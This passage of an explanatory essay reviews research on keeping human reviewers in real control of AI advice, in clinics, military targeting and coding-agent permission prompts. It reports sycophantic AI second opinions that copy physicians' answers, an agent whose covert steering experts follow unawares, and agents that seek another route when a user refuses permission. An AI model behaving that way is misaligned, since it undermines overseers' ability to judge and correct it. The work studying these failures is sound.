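Pooling the trials doesn't yet allow a reliable forecast. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Two of them reported overall scores for diagnosis or treatment, with an average gain of 4.9 points. But the prediction interval, the range within which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −32 to 41. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*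 points out that most randomised trials also used written cases in which somebody had already gathered the facts. And none of the models in these trials is close to the best of late 2026. A stronger model's advice is more worth following, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### When the advice is wrong

Qazi's team also tested what happens when the AI misleads physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores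 by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The comparison group had correct advice, so the 14-point difference mixes two effects: bad advice misled some physicians, and the group missed the help of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong.

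People also reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives three reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how accurate the system is, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's.

A general warning to be sceptical is therefore not much use. In the clinic example, *a* is the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer accepts when she would have decided otherwise, and *b* is the same share for its wrong answers. If a warning lowers both from 0.8 to 0.6, the team's score falls from 864 to 848, although she thinks more independently. A way of presenting advice improves both accuracy and control only if it widens the gap between *a* and *b*, so that she accepts more of the right answers or fewer of the wrong ones.

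### Asking for the person's judgment first

People who see a suggestion before they have formed a view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the AI's, she can't anchor on the AI's answer. This also gives the clinic the unaided answers it needs to calculate *a* and *b*.

In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the clinic's terms, both *a* and *b* fell. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, so committing to an answer may have made them attached to it.

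Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first. But the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect a patient most directly, made up only four of the 19 points per case. On this part, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. In the group that answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

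The order also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its input. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI was given only the case, 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group. The AI's second opinion was therefore partly copied from the physician's. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

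A hospital can avoid this by running the AI's analysis before the AI receives the physician's answer, and showing her the analysis only after she has committed to that answer. However, among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first took about a minute and a half longer per case than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence figure can help a person decide which advice to check. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which participants adjusted how much they relied on the AI according to their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy. Some participants could judge an adviser without being told the right answers, by noticing how it did on questions they felt sure about.

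In the clinic, the 200 scans on which the AI is least confident contain 80 of its 120 errors. Marking those scans would show the reviewer which ones to check most carefully and, unlike routing, would still have her review every scan. But the other 40 errors would be in unmarked scans, which she would probably check less carefully than before.

An AI's stated confidence helps a person judge its advice only if that confidence is calibrated. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which language models mostly said they were 80% to 100% sure, whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should compare the stated confidence with actual results before showing it to anyone.

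An estimate of how accurate the AI's advice is can also come from a source other than the AI itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

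This trial is the most direct evidence that a simple cue can protect physicians from bad advice, but half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, so the cues had unusually many errors to flag. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. And since different models can make the same mistake, the light will sometimes be green when the advice is wrong.

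In-Mind recommends categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead of percentages, because people find it hard to combine a percentage with their own view. Categories are quicker to read, but they hide the difference between, say, 81% and 99%. Whoever decides where "high" begins also gains influence, much as whoever sets the recall threshold does in screening.

### Explaining the advice

An explanation should let a person compare the AI's reasons with what she knows. If the software flags a scan because of a bright spot, and she can see the spot is an old scar, she has grounds to reject the advice. But an explanation can also make the advice more persuasive without helping her judge it.

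Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in 2021 in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged reviews and answered logic questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so *a* and *b* both rose.

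Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of experiments on explainable AI (XAI), which gives reasons for its output. People who received explained advice did better than people without any AI, but only slightly better than people who received unexplained advice, a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so even this small gain may be an overestimate. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others.

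In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

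| Format | Gain over no AI, in percentage points | AI's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 (not significant) | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 63–80% for the first item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but their data only partly support this. GPT-4 was itself right more often when it had to reason step by step, so those radiologists had better advice. The advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this. But in the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 94.0% of the time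 and those who saw a single diagnosis 89.6%, and the difference was no longer significant. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases in which the support could have made the most difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis.

How easily a person can check the AI's advice may matter more than its format. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. If an explanation points to a line in the patient's record or a spot on the image, the physician can look at it in seconds, but several paragraphs of fluent reasoning may take as long to check as the case itself.

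### Making people stop and think

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos thought that explanations fail because people seldom think about them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it, some had to wait for it, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

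People with these forcing features followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw advice with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The features helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, so they may be least effective for reviewers who don't enjoy it, even though those reviewers most need the help.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of the clinic's 1,000 scans would add more than eight hours to the reviewer's work. Limiting the wait to the 200 uncertain scans, which account for two-thirds of the AI's errors, would add only an hour and 40 minutes.

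Reflection helps only if the person has the knowledge and information to judge the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge cause about as many diagnostic failures as mental shortcuts do, and that training aimed only at the shortcuts has had inconsistent results. If the software made the official who signs 60 refusals an hour wait 30 seconds before she could click, the wait would take half her time for each claim and would help only if she had the file open.

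### A short list with a statistical guarantee

The AI can give a list of possible diagnoses instead of just one, with a longer list when its uncertainty is higher. *Conformal prediction* is a method for making such lists so that they contain the right diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, for example 90%.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past cases with confirmed diagnoses. It ranks them from highest to lowest by the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. In the 18th case, that probability was 20%, so from now on the AI lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 20%.

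| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 93% | 45% | 24% |
| Clot in the lung | 4% | 30% | 23% |
| Pneumonia | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Acid reflux | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| Anything else | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| List the physician sees | Heart attack | Heart attack, clot in the lung | All four named diagnoses |

If a new patient resembles the 19 earlier ones, the AI's probability for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in the ranking. In 18 of those places it is at least 20%, so the correct diagnosis is on the list at least 18 times out of 20. This guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the lists then get longer. A real hospital would use hundreds of past cases, because with only 19 the rate it gets could differ a good deal from 90%.

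The guarantee is an average over all patients. Of 1,000 patients, 900 might have common conditions and 100 rare ones. If the lists included the correct diagnosis for 846 of the first group and 54 of the second, the overall rate would be 90%, but the lists would omit the correct diagnosis for nearly half of the patients with rare conditions. The guarantee also no longer holds if the patient population changes, for example in an epidemic.

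In a randomised trial in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with such lists than with fixed-length lists with the same guarantee. In an experiment by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, 2,751 participants classified images with the help of prediction sets. People who had to choose from the set did better than people who could choose any answer.

This restriction improves accuracy but reduces the person's control. It prevents her from choosing a wrong answer outside the list, but also from choosing the right answer if the list omits it. If the list is guaranteed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, it could omit the right answer for as many as 100 of every 1,000 patients. A physician who had examined one of these patients and was sure of the diagnosis could not enter it. A hospital that wants to keep the physician in control could let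 her go outside the list if she gives a reason, and then count how often she was right to do so.

Spitzer and colleagues tested a different kind of list, which always had five items and came with no guarantee. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own answer at least 63% of the time, even though they could see four alternatives. Any list ordered by probability could have the same effect, because putting an option first still amounts to recommending it.

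### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes leaving out the AI's recommendation. Miller argues that a recommendation with an explanation only lets people accept or reject it. In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the person names the possibilities she is considering, and the system gives her the evidence for and against each. This is closer to how experts work, since they usually already have some hypotheses.

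Suppose a radiologist is deciding whether a lump is cancer. The system reports that an irregular edge like this one is six times as common in cancers as in harmless lumps, and that going two years without growth is a fifth as common in cancers as in harmless lumps. If the two findings are independent, they multiply the odds of cancer by 6 × 1/5 = 1.2, so they almost cancel out. A program that reported only "no cancer, 70%" would hide this conflict. A radiologist who sees the conflict might look for an earlier scan to check whether the lump really hasn't grown.

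Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024. People made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less when it gave them evidence for and against each hypothesis than when it gave them a recommendation. They also became slightly more likely to miss out on good advice. The result is promising, but it comes from simple tasks and an AI of modest ability.

Evaluative AI's weakness is that the person has to combine the evidence herself. If the AI combines it much better than she does, hiding its conclusion makes her decisions less accurate. The method makes most sense where the person has knowledge the AI lacks, or where the choice depends on values. The AI still influences the decision, because it selects the evidence. If it offers five points for one option and two for the other, most people will understand which one it would recommend.

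### Advice that people don't notice following

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. With help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each analysed data from an invented farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advice scheme.

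The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article, adds that the agent was told to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

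Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Forming a view beforehand gave only limited protection against the agent's influence. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

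The study doesn't show that the specialists made mistakes, since both options were defensible. The agent may well have improved their work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The 15% figure also doesn't prove that people were unaware of the agent's influence, because someone justifying a method normally gives the reasons for it without saying who suggested them. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

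The effect on the four choices is large and beyond reasonable doubt, but the effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's position raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips and the one for the recommendation alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

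This kind of influence matters for control even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. If ten teams use the same model and reach the same conclusion, a manager may mistake it for ten independent judgments. A record of reasons, which the benefits agency needs to defend its decisions, would not reveal the problem either, because the official could write down the software's arguments and sincerely regard them as her own.

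Much of an AI's influence seems to come from the reasons it gives. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's bare answers to moral questions had little effect on participants. When it also gave reasons, people went along with it about as often as they did with a human majority, and they were more satisfied with their answers than people in the other groups. Making people aware of the influence may not be enough to stop it. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) noticed that an AI was tailoring its case for an investment to them, but they still changed their rankings in response.

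According to 凤凰网, the Anthropic team suggests that agents should present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first, but the study tested neither. Its result on people who had already taken a side suggests that asking first would not be enough if the agent then argues against their view.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Accuracy | Independent judgment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
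| Person answers first | No clear overall difference from showing the AI first | Protects it, because people agree with the AI less | Time, and good advice loses influence too |
| Confidence cues | Raised physicians' scores when half of the advice was wrong | Helps the person choose what to check | Confident errors get less attention |
| Explanations | Small gain beyond the advice alone | Can weaken it, by making all advice more persuasive | Time to read and check them |
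| Forced reflection | Fewer errors from wrong advice | Protects it, but more for some people than others | Delay and annoyance |
| Prediction set, free choice | Better than lists of a fixed length | Leaves the decision open, if the order does not suggest an answer | The right answer is sometimes missing |
| Prediction set, compulsory | Better than free choice | Reduces it | The person can't correct a faulty list |
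| Evidence for and against | Better than a recommendation in one test | Protects it, if the selection of evidence is fair | Effort, and some good advice goes unused |

Confidence cues and evidence for and against each option seem most likely to support both accuracy and human control, though the case for each rests mainly on a single experiment. Forced reflection can also support both if the clinic reserves it for uncertain cases. Compulsory prediction sets mainly improve accuracy, while asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice mainly supports control. Asking first also gives the clinic a record of unaided answers, which it needs to test whether any of the other designs works for its own staff.

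The designs can be combined. A physician could commit to a diagnosis while the AI analyses the case without seeing her answer. If they agree and the AI's confidence has proved reliable, she moves on. If they disagree, she sees the evidence for both diagnoses, with links to the record, before she decides. This would focus her time on the cases where she or the AI must be wrong, but it would miss cases where both make the same error. None of the experiments above tested the whole combination, so a hospital that adopts it should first try it on old cases with known outcomes.

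## Testing whether human control works, and keeping it working

A reviewer who officially has enough time, information and authority can still let the AI's errors through. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), checks on oversight under the EU's AI Act will probably range from simple checklists to experiments on how well it works in a particular setting. A checklist can confirm that a system has an override button, but to find out whether reviewers press it when they should, an organisation has to record what they do and test them on recommendations it knows to be wrong. This takes experience in running studies with people, so a small clinic may have to hire someone who has it.

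### What to log

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the file | She may leave a file open while doing something else |
| Files and images opened before the decision | Whether she could have known the facts | Opening a file isn't reading it |
| Overrides and agreements, with reasons | Which errors she notices, and why she agrees | She may repeat the AI's reasons |
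| What happened after each override | Whether the override changed the outcome | The outcome may be in another department's records |
| Cases already reviewed that day | Whether her attention fades | Harder cases may come later in the day |
| The right answer, once known | Whether the override was correct | It may arrive late, or only for some cases |

Organisations easily forget to check whether overrides take effect. A radiologist may change "no recall" to "recall" after the system has sent the woman her all-clear. With AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, stopping one step may not prevent the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses permission. Organisations should therefore log each case through to its outcome. They should also make a practice override now and then and time how long it takes to work.

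If people must write a reason only when they override the AI, agreeing is always less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason whether people agree or override, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

### Why counting overrides is not enough

The clinic's reviewer whose team scored 885 in the earlier example makes 65 overrides in 1,000 scans. She catches 35 of the AI's 120 errors and spoils 30 good decisions, a net gain of five. Two colleagues could make just as many overrides with very different results:

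| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors caught | Good decisions spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's reviewer | 65 | 35 | 30 | 885 |
| One who overrides at random | 65 | 8 | 57 | 831 |
| An excellent one | 65 | 60 | 5 | 935 |

A manager who saw only the override rate of 6.5% could not tell the reviewers apart. If the manager set a minimum override rate to discourage rubber-stamping, the second reviewer would meet it without opening a file.

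Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. It may fall because the AI has improved or because the reviewer has stopped checking its output. It can also change while the software stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A test in the first month may therefore reveal little about how people will use the tool in the second year.

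### How to place seeded errors

Seeded errors let the clinic measure how often the reviewer catches a wrong recommendation without waiting years for outcomes. It could run the test like this:

1. Collect old scans for which later tests have established the right answer, including scans the AI really got wrong. Errors that somebody invents for the test are often easier to spot.
2. Choose 50 scans with a wrong recommendation and 50 with a right one. Without the right ones, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect result.
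3. Mix them into the normal work under new patient numbers, early and late in the day, so that they look like any other case.
4. Tell the staff that the clinic runs such tests, but not when.
5. Stop the decision on each test scan before it reaches a patient's record, and tell the reviewer afterwards how she did.

Planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, including omissions. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which cites these figures, found that language models checking clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions, and none of five types of remedy fixed this. A hospital that uses AI to check its notes should still test whether anyone notices omissions.

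### How to read the results

Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of the 50 seeded errors. Her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could be about 67% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). The range would be 49% to 94% if she had caught 8 of 10, and 74% to 85% if she had caught 160 of 200. Fifty errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two fairly good ones.

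The 50 correct recommendations matter as much, because most of the AI's answers are correct. Suppose she wrongly rejects five of them, or 10%. If she did the same on the clinic's 1,000 scans, she would catch 96 of the 120 errors but wrongly reject 88 of the 880 correct recommendations, a net gain of only eight correct decisions. With only 50 cases to go on, though, her true rate of wrong rejections could be anywhere from 4% to 21%, which is between 38 and 188 of the 880. The test would show that she notices errors without establishing that her review improves the decisions.

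The clinic should also compare the reviewer's catch rate on seeded errors with her catch rate on real errors that come to light later. She caught 35 of the AI's 120 real errors, or 29%. If she catches 80% of the seeded errors, they are probably too easy, or she has recognised them as tests.

The test and the log together can suggest why someone missed an error. The table links each pattern to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

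| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| She misses errors and has not opened the file | Too little time, or habit | Caseload |
| She studies the file and still misses them | She doesn't know where the AI fails, or lacks a fact | Training or information |
| She notes a doubt but approves anyway | She fears the consequences of overriding | Targets and appraisals |
| She overrides, but the outcome stays the same | The override doesn't work | The system itself |
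| She catches errors early in the day but not later | Fatigue | Length of sessions |

When an override has no effect, retraining the reviewer would achieve nothing, since she has already done her job.

### Why people miss more errors as errors grow rarer

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists' ability to detect it. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

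The number of radiologists was small, and people may concentrate harder when they know they are in an experiment. But laboratory studies had similar results. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report something, which can be sensible. Suppose an odd feature on a scan is 20 times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is wrong on 12% of scans, there is a 73% chance that it is wrong on a scan with this feature, and the reviewer should override it. If the AI is wrong on only 0.5% of scans, the chance is 9%, and she should usually accept its answer or look for more evidence. A reviewer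 of a very accurate AI will therefore miss some errors even if she reasons perfectly.

A more accurate AI can be the better choice even if human reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. If a clinic's AI made 120 errors per 1,000 scans and reviewers missed 12% of them, about 14 would get through. If a more accurate AI made 12 errors per 1,000 scans and reviewers missed 30% of them, about four would get through.

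Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people who label data for AI. Combining several people's labels usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but in one study, where a tenth of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and groups missed even more. The arithmetic of majority votes explains this. If each of three people independently misses 30% of targets, a majority vote misses 22%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses 65%. A team whose reviewers miss most errors should let a single objection trigger a closer look instead of taking a vote.

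Seeded errors also distort a test more when the AI's real errors are rare. Adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 of the clinic's scans raises the share of errors from 12% to 16%, which probably makes little difference. If the AI made only one error in 1,000 scans, the same test would make errors about 50 times as common, and reviewers would look more alert than they normally are. A realistic test of a very accurate AI therefore takes a long time. At one seeded error per 200 real scans, the clinic would need 10,000 scans to place all 50.

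### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) described a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to pick people as targets. The magazine investigated with its sister publication, Local Call, and relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) reports that the two publications also shared the accounts with the Guardian.

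According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets about two weeks into the war and found the program right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check of identity was whether the target was a man. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". A separate examination of the expected harm to civilians still followed.

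The army rejected this account in a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

| Condition of control | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No need to look at the raw intelligence or the program's reasons | Analysts must examine each target independently |
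| Power to reject | They were to treat the output much like an order, unless the target was a woman | Analysts verify that each target meets the legal definitions |
| Time | About 20 seconds | No figure |
| Aim | Constant pressure for more targets | Strikes only on military targets, with an assessment of each |

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army mostly described its directives and the officers described what they did. A log of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened could settle much of the dispute, but outsiders have no access to one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also notes that outsiders lack access to the army's systems. On the available evidence, RUSI's analyst thinks the tools served speed more than accuracy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes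 two scholars, Renic and Schwarz, who go further, arguing that such systems exist to increase the number of targets.

If the officers were right, the check failed mainly because the person doing it knew too little. The officers mentioned that the program could confuse a militant with his brother, or with a civil defence worker who has similar phone habits. Someone who listens only for a man's voice can't notice either mistake. More time would not have helped unless the officer also had to look at the intelligence. A test with seeded errors would have exposed this at once, since every wrongly marked man would have passed the check. Even a careful officer might have had poor information, because Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

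The reported sample of several hundred targets measured the program's accuracy but not whether people caught its errors. The sample also went out of date because, according to one officer, the army lowered the rating at which it would attack on days without enough targets, which added police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% accuracy found in the sample could not be assumed to hold for these extra people. If it did hold for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

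If the officers' account is right, control had moved from them to their commanders, who chose the threshold and accepted the error rate. The officers' approvals should therefore not shift responsibility away from the commanders. The judgment would have to be different if the army is right that each target was independently examined, which the officers say did not happen.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

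Software developers now approve AI actions far more often than any officer approved targets, usually with much less at stake. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and may ask permission before doing something that could cause damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its agent Codex, 720 would have required a person's approval.

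Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 97% of permission prompts. This could be reasonable, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran, in effect, a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

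The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", an automatic check by another AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Asking them to approve every action in addition to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have added dozens of interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose a real database. But even if real developers caught several times as many, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands that got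 past the check.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 43% of active users of the command-line version had rules that in effect let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar rules at OpenAI. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. A prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains.

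In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners describe growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. A vendor should therefore not treat many approvals as evidence that a user trusts the agent and wants it to have more freedom. Some practitioners also found that agents did more than asked without exceeding their permissions, so no permission prompt would have caught the problem.

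Experienced users seem to let an AI agent run without approvals more often, but also to interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

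That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether the interruptions prevented harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. In early 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. On Anthropic's service for other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of the agents' simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex.

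Reviewing the finished work instead is also difficult because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, agents make errors that do not show in the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who used an agent's record of its steps also missed small but important errors. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate. An organisation that judged the display only by asking its reviewers how well it worked would have wrongly concluded that it improved their accuracy.

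Asking people about fewer, larger matters is more promising. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of these rejections probably reflected what the user wanted rather than a danger, but they show that people do read plans and use their power to change them. Under OpenAI's automatic review, only three of the 720 actions ended with a question to the user. The user has time to think about those three but never sees the 713 that the reviewing AI approved, so someone should audit a sample of them.

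### How skills fade

Oversight also weakens over months and years. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on expert interviews and earlier research, concludes that as agents prove useful, their operators review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. The operators may also lose the skills they need to judge the AI's work.

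Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the task is hardest, but automation has deprived them of practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant do well because they once ran it by hand, which their successors won't have done. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators almost never practise on the real system.

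The best-known evidence of this problem with modern AI comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres then did some examinations with the AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

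| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI was 6 percentage points lower after AI was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference.

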